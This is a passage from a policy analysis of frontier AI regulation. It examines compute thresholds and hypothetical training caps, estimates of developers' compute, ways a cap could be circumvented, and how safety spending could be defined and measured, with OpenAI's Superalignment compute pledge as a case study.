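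The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. The institute publishes it indicator by indicator, along with the survey answers, and has separate entries for incident reporting and internal deployment. The evidence dates from June 2026, which is too late for a baseline for SB 53, since that law had already been in force for five months. It is a reasonable starting point for the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced seven weeks after the evidence closed, although some companies may have anticipated the bill. The evidence already reflects whatever the state laws had changed by then, as a baseline for a federal bill should.

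## Compute thresholds and caps

Scoring documents helps little with a rule written in FLOP, because such a rule depends on the size of a training run. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶ FLOP determine what each law covers. Neither law caps the size of training runs, so the cap of 10²⁸ FLOP in the examples below is hypothetical.

Crossing a compute threshold affects a developer only through the duties attached to it. For a company that already does more than those duties require, crossing adds only some paperwork, so it has no reason to train a smaller model. According to Mondaq's summary of California's law, a developer that crosses the threshold but falls short of the revenue test is subject only to the model reports and whistleblower protections. A threshold may therefore change more by covering one developer that falls short of its duties than by covering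 twenty that already exceed them.

### Counting covered developers

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most counts rely on Epoch AI's estimates. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it believed were below that level but could not rule out being above it. Twelve companies trained the 33 models: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Only two models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore reduced the number of developers above it from twelve to two.

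Some of these estimates are much more accurate than others. If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from, training compute is simple to calculate, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For some other models, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run. For many closed models it has neither figure, so it fits a curve relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, and uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute. In its test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

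An error of that size can easily put a developer on the wrong side of the line. The mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average factor of 2.2 means a standard deviation of about 1 in natural logarithms. GPT-4.5 was 0.45 below California's line on that scale (ln 0.64 = −0.45), so it had about a one-in-three chance of really being above it. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI placed GPT-4.5 above the line and no longer included Claude Opus 4 among the models it tracked above it. Both lists give two covered developers, but they are xAI and Anthropic in the first and xAI and OpenAI in the second. Adding up each developer's probability of having at least one model over the line is better than counting each one as in or out.

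The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted a recent release in which Anthropic said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, including reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply pointed out that the claim concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. One model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring Anthropic under the law.

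Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projections extrapolated investment, chip performance and the number of notable models released each year. They included only publicly known models with a new training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count once. The three models that CSIS reported in May 2026 are far fewer than even the conservative projection for 2027. Part of the shortfall may be due to missing data, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. But Anthropic's statement suggests that developers have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied.

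### Revenue and spending tests

An earlier draft of SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law adds a $500 million revenue test, which can only shorten the list of developers with the full set of duties. For now the test probably excludes no major developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue in the billions, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts because the law includes affiliates. The test will matter more as smaller companies cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. It would also let a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell train the largest model in the world and escape most of the law.

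A test based on spending would close that gap. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing duties on the developer, for example on its annual spending on AI research and development (R&D) or on compute, rather than on the compute used for one model. If the threshold were $1 billion a year in R&D compute, OpenAI would have qualified in 2024 with about $5 billion, while the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, at $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable years, would not. Anthropic would almost certainly have qualified in 2025, whatever the size of its models. However, outsiders would need the developer's accounts to check the figure, and a company near the threshold could dispute which expenses count as R&D.

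California's vetoed SB 1047 combined compute and money differently, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if they also cost at least $100 million. Its drafters added the cost condition after critics objected that falling computing costs would bring more and more ordinary models above the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so each 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $98 million. At that price, the two conditions would cover nearly the same models. As chips become cheaper, the cost condition would exempt more models that the compute threshold alone would cover.

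### Bunching below the line

If developers train slightly smaller models to avoid a threshold's duties, as critics of SB 53 fear, there will be an unusual number of models just under the threshold and a gap just above it, a pattern called *bunching*. The gap will be wider if the duties cost more. In an invented example, the duties cost $2 million per model, and a developer whose ideal model would use *c* × 10²⁶ FLOP loses 50(*c* − 1)² million dollars by stopping at 10²⁶. Stopping is worthwhile when the loss is below $2 million, so models that would have used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would all end up just under the threshold. If the duties cost $12.5 million, the gap would extend to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

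Public estimates are too imprecise to reveal such a gap. In its main database, Epoch AI treats its "Confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "Speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty. Errors this large would hide a gap 20% wide. A regulator could run the test by using developers' own compute records to compare the distribution of model sizes before and after the threshold took effect.

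Six of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European line, where there would be a gap if developers were avoiding it. This is only weak evidence against avoidance, because all six predate the EU duties and the list omits the models just below the line, which are needed for comparison. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is included because of a judgment call. Its developer's statements implied 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. Developers also gain less from staying just below the European line than below California's, because the European AI Office can designate smaller models.

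A model below the threshold is not in itself evidence of avoidance. Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with SB 53, and a company avoiding the threshold would stop just short of it rather than use "considerably less". Developers also have ordinary reasons for smaller runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5, released before SB 53 became law, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. It attributed the pause in scaling to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models.

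### When a cap would start to bind

For a cap, the analyst needs to know when developers would want to exceed it. Let C₀ be the compute of the largest run so far, and let *g* be the factor by which the largest run grows each year. After *t* years, the largest run will use C₀ × *g*ᵗ. A cap of K starts to bind when this equals K, and taking logarithms gives:

*t* = ln(K / C₀) / ln(*g*)

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. It estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times Grok 4's compute, so at that growth rate it would bind after ln(20) / ln(5), or 1.9 years.

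Growth may be slower than that. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of the increase since 2018, and expects this contribution could end after 2027. Removing that third on a logarithmic scale would reduce growth from 5 times a year to 5^(2/3), or about 2.9 times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity of chips added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This figure covers the whole industry, so it is only a rough guide to growth in the largest training run.

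| Yearly growth of the largest run | Basis | Years from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Top of Epoch AI's range | 1.7 |
| 5 times | Trend since 2020 | 1.9 |
| 4 times | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 2.2 |
| 2.9 times | Trend without longer runs | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times | Growth in new computing capacity | 3.3 |

The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, 1.9 years ends in the middle of 2027. On the same trend, some developer should have trained a model with almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but nobody has publicly identified one. If such a run took place in secret, the cap is close to binding. If Grok 4 is still the largest model, the 1.9 years run from December 2026 and end in late 2028. Grok 4's own figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated it from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far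 xAI had scaled up. An error of factor *f* in that figure shifts the date by ln(*f*) / ln(*g*) years. If the true figure were three times higher, the cap would bind about eight months sooner at a growth rate of five times a year.

Developers would also reach the cap at different times. One whose largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, and whose largest run grows fivefold each year, would reach it after 2.9 years, a year later than xAI. A cap therefore constrains the leader first and gives the others time to catch up, so a developer's attitude to a proposed cap may depend on whether it is ahead or behind.

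This arithmetic applies only if developers keep wanting larger runs. Extending the past trend gives only a guess at what they would do without a cap, and GPT-5 broke the trend with no cap in place. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the five-times trend had held, that would have happened about five months after Grok 4. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that in early 2025 such a run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

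### What a cap on single runs leaves alone

Even a binding cap would restrict only a small part of developers' use of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of the runs that produced released models with each company's total spending on R&D compute. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about $0.5 billion of $5 billion, or 9.6%. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

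MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 25% utilisation (the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves) and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. That is more than twice the figure implied by Grok 4, which shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

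These are shares of spending, but a cap would apply to FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that takes 10% of the money performs about 18% of the operations, which is still a minority. The finding also rests on only three companies, and the two with audited spending are much smaller than the developers most likely to reach a cap.

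A cap on final training runs can increase spending on other R&D compute. If a cap had halved OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024, the company would have had $250 million left over, enough to expand the rest of its R&D compute by nearly 6%. Whether that shift would make a dangerous model less likely depends on how well experiments substitute for larger runs, which the spending figures don't measure.

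### Ways around a cap

A developer's options depend on how the law counts compute. SB 53 adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A cap with the same definition would stop a developer from avoiding it by dividing one model's training into stages. For example, a base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed California's threshold after another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the cap counted only pretraining, the developer could move as much work as it liked into the later stages. Under the broader definition, however, a company that keeps updating one model for years will eventually reach the cap, even if no single update is large.

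The definition does not cover separate models, so a developer could train several specialised models, each under the cap, and connect them with software to work as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that powerful AI systems already combine models this way, and that their capabilities increasingly come from the surrounding software and the compute used to run them. SB 53's list also omits experiments on smaller models, although a developer may learn from them how to get more from the same number of operations.

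The law's total covers only training, so it also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses when it works longer on a problem. A cap might push developers to rely more on longer answers, since they could use the chips that a larger training run would have needed. This has some cost for them, because they pay for a training run once but for longer answers each time a customer asks a question.

Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is harder to deal with because the student model's total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. A developer under a cap could do the same to a larger model trained in a country without a cap. If every developer worldwide observed the cap, no teacher could exceed it, but a student could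 still gain much of a teacher's ability with far less compute.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap even if no one tries to evade it. After Anthropic's disclosure, BackslashN worried that if frontier models need no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, international agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters would miss dangerous work on smaller ones. One response is to measure the models instead. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time in December 2026 and suggested it as a measure for pacing the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A limit on perplexity would cover improvements from any source, including distillation and better algorithms. However, a developer can calculate the compute of a planned run in advance, but would learn a model's perplexity only by training it.

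### Developers' total compute

Because a cap on single runs leaves so much out, an analyst also needs to know each developer's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
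| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI divided that power among the types of chip Nvidia had sold each year, calculated the number of chips from each type's power draw, and converted the result into H100 equivalents. It allowed for rounding and for a 10% chance that the disclosed figure included cooling and other overheads. As a check, it repeated the estimate using OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The two methods agreed less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

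The other developers have disclosed less. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and use many of them for advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI (2026) calls these two estimates substantially uncertain. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic could also change by 10% to 25% because there is no agreed way to count chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's models for its own customers.

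Total compute limits how large a run can be, so it is a useful check on the cap formula. At 30% utilisation and the chip speed in Denain and Wu's formula, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed more than seven months for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, with no chips left to serve customers. A fleet four times larger could do it in eight weeks, or in about seven months with a quarter of its chips. OpenAI's fleet grew by roughly that factor in both 2024 and 2025. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP could therefore hardly have bound OpenAI in 2025, but it might in 2027.

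Little is public about how developers use their compute. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and running models for users. If final training runs were still a tenth of R&D spending, they took about 5% of the company's compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Only the developer knows the exact FLOP count of each run, the size of the runs behind models it never released, and how it divides R&D compute between experiments, final training and safety work. A regulator enforcing a cap would need at least the first two.

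## Measuring what developers spend on safety

A law could also require developers to devote a minimum share of their R&D to safety. Whether this minimum would bind depends on the share they already devote, which no frontier developer appears to publish. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because the industry has no agreed definition of safety work, so two honest accountants could report shares for the same company that differ by a factor of ten.

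### What counts as safety work

Six kinds of work could count as safety spending. Alignment research looks for ways to make models do what their developers intend, and includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Misuse filters block harmful requests. Security protects model weights and customer data, and keeps models inside the systems meant to contain them. Reliability work reduces mistakes and outages. Policy work includes writing safety frameworks and dealing with governments.

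| Kind of work | Narrow definition | Middle definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse filters | No | Only against severe harms | Yes |
| Security | No | Only for model weights and containment | Yes |
| Reliability | No | No | Yes |
| Policy work | No | No | Yes |

The narrow definition gives the spending figure that is hardest to inflate, but it leaves out most of what the new laws require. A developer could stop testing its models for dangerous capabilities without changing its safety spending under this definition. The middle definition comes closest to the contents of a safety framework, but deciding what it covers takes some judgment, since one filter may block both questions about nerve agents and requests for pornography. The broad definition includes nearly anything that makes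 a product more trustworthy, and some things that don't, such as a policy team that lobbies against a safety bill.

Even the narrow definition can greatly overstate safety spending, because it can include work that also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave this as an example of current techniques for aligning AI. The technique also does much to make chatbots pleasant enough that people pay for them. A company that counts all its spending on the technique as alignment work could report a high safety share without employing anyone who works on catastrophic risk.

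One way to decide whether doubtful cases count as safety spending is to ask whether the company would do the work even if its models posed no severe risk. Most reliability work would not count, because customers demand it. But this test depends on motives, which an auditor can't inspect, so a law would probably have to list the activities that count and accept that some borderline work will be misclassified.

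Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026, and it is hard to say how much this added to its safety staff. The move added nobody under the narrow definition and all 150 under the broad one. Under the middle definition, the increase depends on how many of them went to guarding model weights and containing models, which can't be worked out from a single total for three kinds of work. The total also doesn't show how long they will stay. If all 150 return to product work after three months, the move amounts to about 38 person-years.

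The move was still costly because those engineers stopped building things Anthropic could sell. But some of the work would have paid for itself, because a company selling to large businesses loses customers when its service fails or leaks data. The transfer is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's safety spending, though it is decent evidence that the company's priorities changed that month.

### Money, compute, staff and publications

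An analyst who has settled on a definition still has to choose what to count.

| Measure | What it captures | Who publishes it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, chips and contractors together | Companies publish totals, without a line for safety | Too high if the company picks the definition |
| Compute | Experiments, tests and safety training | Nobody, for safety alone | Too low for work that needs people more than chips |
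| Staff | Who works on safety | Outsiders, from job profiles | Too low where safety work is spread across other teams |
| Publications | Research the company chooses to release | Companies' own websites | Too low for secret work such as security |

Headcount and compute can give very different estimates of one company's safety effort. A policy analyst uses almost no compute, while a large automated test of a new model may use thousands of chips and only three engineers. Money is the best single measure in principle because it puts people and chips on the same scale, but in practice the developer controls both the spending records and the definition of safety spending.

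#### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the closest view of one developer's costs. Companies file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed its form on 26 October 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts this at 55% of revenue, down from 201%.

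Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. If free access cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, only about 11% higher.

Press coverage of the filing and its 2 November amendment has reported no separate figure for safety. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Outsiders therefore can't separate the compute used for research from that used for training, let alone identify the share used for safety research.

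The filing's cover page states that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but this duty comes with no minimum safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be understandable in a document written for investors, since a developer has reason to look thrifty to shareholders and generous to legislators. It can do both as long as nobody has fixed the definition of safety spending. A regulator should prefer figures given to investors over those given to legislators, because securities law punishes false statements.

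The amendment also shows a problem with measuring compute in dollars. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.81 billion for the first nine months, which implies $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half. About $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic had contracted at short notice, at much higher prices than its long-term deals, hurt the quarter's results. If the safety teams kept the same chips and the expensive ones went to customers, safety's share of compute spending would fall faster than its share of the chips. A floor written in chip-hours would avoid this, although chip-hours are hard to compare when chips differ in speed.

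#### A share of what?

The choice of denominator affects the measured safety share about as much as the definition of safety does. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Anthropic devoted 8% of its training, research and internal compute to safety in the first half of both years.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical safety compute | $96 million | $474 million |
| Share of training, research and internal use | 8% | 8% |
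| Share of all compute and infrastructure | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Share of revenue | 8.3% | 2.9% |

This company's safety spending would appear to fall if measured against revenue and rise if measured against total compute, even though its priorities had not changed. Its revenue had grown fourteenfold and its research compute about fivefold.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much a developer is investing in more capable models, though it attracts legislators because auditors check it and it is hard to disguise. One-third of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been $5.43 billion, or 92% of what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. By contrast, revenue understates the spending of a company with large losses. OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.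 A floor set as a percentage of OpenAI's revenue would have been less than 40% as high as one set at the same percentage of its costs.

R&D expense is a better base because it includes salaries as well as chips, and companies already report it under accounting rules, though they have some freedom in what they count as research. R&D compute comes closest to the resource that safety teams compete for inside a developer, but it is also the figure outsiders know least about. Epoch AI's split for OpenAI, described earlier, only separates final training runs from everything else.

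#### Headcounts

The main public estimate of safety staff comes from Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies would not give Olson their staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

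Glass.ai used something close to the broad definition, counting security staff, people working to protect users' mental health, temporary fellows and even bug bounty participants, who are usually not employees. This would push the estimate up. But the firm must have missed some safety staff, because many people at these companies have uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff". Three of the four companies told Olson that the numbers were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that 119 people "materially understates" its safety staff because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Even if Glass.ai found only a third of the people it was looking for, the true share would be about 10%.

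Anthropic's objection has some merit. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time specialists, but a count based on job titles will miss all of them. However, nobody can test this defence unless the company counts the hours. A developer that wants credit for safety work spread across its teams could ask staff to record their time, as companies that claim tax credits for research often do.

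The share at Anthropic is also uncertain because its workforce grew so quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up about 170% from a year earlier, when there would have been around 1,960. Glass.ai counted 119 people some time before the column appeared in March, which would be 6.1% of the smaller workforce and 2.2% of the larger. Adding the 150 transferred engineers would more than double Anthropic's safety staff, to 5.1% of the September workforce. A reorganisation that added nobody to alignment research could therefore account for most of the safety staff in a later count.

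After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in safety research, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would have to direct its talent toward checking its systems "even more so than it has already". Anyone checking in 2028 whether this happened will need a 2026 figure that Anthropic counted in the same way, and no such baseline exists.

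#### Counting papers

The main advantage of measuring publications is that they are free to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's had fallen steadily. The post concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dated from 2023.

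The data don't support a conclusion that strong. If a company publishes 12 safety posts a year while its total grows from 16 posts to 30 because it now has products to explain, its safety share falls from 75% to 40% even though its safety research hasn't shrunk. The post acknowledges that this may have happened at Anthropic. It also warns against comparing the companies directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic select what goes on a blog while DeepMind lists papers. Titles are also weak evidence, since a paper on reading a model's internal states might be interpretability research or a way to make the model run faster.

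Publication counts also miss research that a company chooses not to publish. Security teams rarely publish, and the post mentions DeepMind safety researchers who found it harder than others to get permission to publish. A falling count could mean less research or more secrecy, and an analyst would need to know which before using it as evidence of a developer's practice. Publication counts are also nearly useless as a baseline for a spending floor, because a paper that took one person a month counts the same as one that used a computing cluster for six months.

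### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best available evidence on how a floor could fail is what happened after OpenAI publicly promised a specific share of its compute to safety research. On 5 July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised this problem "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

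The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dispersed the remaining staff, about 25 people. Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. According to his half-dozen sources, the team got a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between resets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source told him that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

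The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which makes the central claim hard to dismiss. Five sources said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while another said it had been there from the start.

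According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This fits Kahn's account, although the New Yorker and Kahn may have relied on some of the same people.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company rather than one team, and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports that reading of the pledge. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. If OpenAI now counts those efforts toward the 20%, it has moved from the narrow definition to the broad one after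 making the promise.

#### What the wording left open

| Open question | Reading that asks less of OpenAI | Reading that asks more |
|---|---|---|
| What had OpenAI "secured"? | Chips running in July 2023 | Those chips plus capacity it had contracted for later |
| 20% over what period? | One year's compute, spread over four years | 20% in each of the four years |
| When is it due? | Mostly in the final year | In equal amounts |
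| What is the unit? | Number of chips, however old | Computing power |
| What work counts? | All safety work | Superintelligence alignment |
| Does existing work count? | Yes | No |

One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk of it in the fourth. The percentages are of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the first reading would require four times as much compute in total as either of the others. A team that received 1% or 2% in its first year would be far behind on the first two schedules but on time for the last. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI has not broken the pledge yet.

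OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many readers took this to mean a fifth of all its compute. Because the amount was fixed, it shrank as a share of the total as the company grew. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing fleet grew about fourfold in 2024 and about fourfold again in 2025, so a fifth of the fleet at the end of 2023 would have been about 1.25% of the fleet two years later. OpenAI could have kept the promise as written and still given safety a share close to the New Yorker's figure. When compute grows this fast, a minimum share for safety has to apply to current compute.

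Old hardware complicates the count further. If a company gives its safety team 20% of its chips, and those chips are a third as fast as the others, the team has 7.7% of the computing power. The company would meet a 20% minimum if it were measured in chips, but not if it were measured in FLOP.

We don't know whether the pledge had any additional effect. Without it the team might have received nothing, in which case the promise of 20% led to 1% or 2%, and to an experiment, published in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The episode shows that the team had very little to appeal to when managers turned down its requests, because nobody reported the promised quantity or wrote down how it was defined.

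### The call for one-third

The best-known proposal for a floor is larger. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, Science, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. The research it called for included oversight of systems smarter than people, robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, so its definition is at least as wide as the middle one, and "ethical use" probably makes it wider. The proposal was an appeal rather than a draft statute, and the fraction reflects a judgment about priorities, not an estimate of what a particular research programme would cost.

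There is a good economic argument for some floor on safety spending. A developer that discovers how to make models safer bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals can copy the method and the public is safer too. Developers will therefore tend to spend less than would be best for everyone. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that gives compute to alignment may fall behind a rival that uses its compute to train its next model. A floor that covers every leading developer removes much of that disadvantage. A floor set as a share of R&D also rises as R&D grows, whereas a fixed sum would be trivial within two years at current growth rates.

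OpenAI's pledge suggests another argument for a legal minimum, based on company politics. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough standing to win compute for the team. With a legal minimum, the head of a safety team could cite the requirement in a budget meeting even after the team's senior supporter has left.

### Three floors applied to Anthropic

Applied to Anthropic's $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026, these proposals would have set a floor of $0.59 billion at 10%, $1.19 billion at 20%, and $1.98 billion at one-third. Bengio and his colleagues asked for one-third of the whole R&D budget, which would be higher because the $5.93 billion excludes salaries.

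We do not know how much of this Anthropic already spends, so the shares below are hypothetical. Suppose that alignment research takes 2% of the company's compute, that dangerous-capability tests, severe-misuse filters and the protection of model weights take another 6%, and that all other work that could be called safety takes a further 17%. The company's safety share is then 2%, 8% or 25%, depending on how safety is defined. The table gives its slack, which is negative when the company falls short of the requirement.

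| Hypothetical safety share | Spending | Floor of 10% | Floor of 20% | Floor of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (narrow) | $0.12 billion | −$0.47 billion | −$1.07 billion | −$1.86 billion |
| 8% (middle) | $0.47 billion | −$0.12 billion | −$0.71 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| 25% (broad) | $1.48 billion | +$0.89 billion | +$0.30 billion | −$0.49 billion |

Depending on how safety spending is defined, a 20% floor would require this company to add more than $1 billion to its safety spending in six months, or nothing. Refining the $5.93 billion estimate would not settle which. Using the higher figure of $6.57 billion would raise the 20% floor by about $0.13 billion, while the choice of definition changes the company's measured safety spending by $1.36 billion. The definition therefore matters more than whether the floor is 10% or 20%, and legislators should settle it first.

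Only the one-third floor exceeds the company's spending in every row, and the size of that shortfall varies almost fourfold across rows. The shortfall may also overstate the rule's effect, because the company might have raised its share without the rule.

### Relabelling

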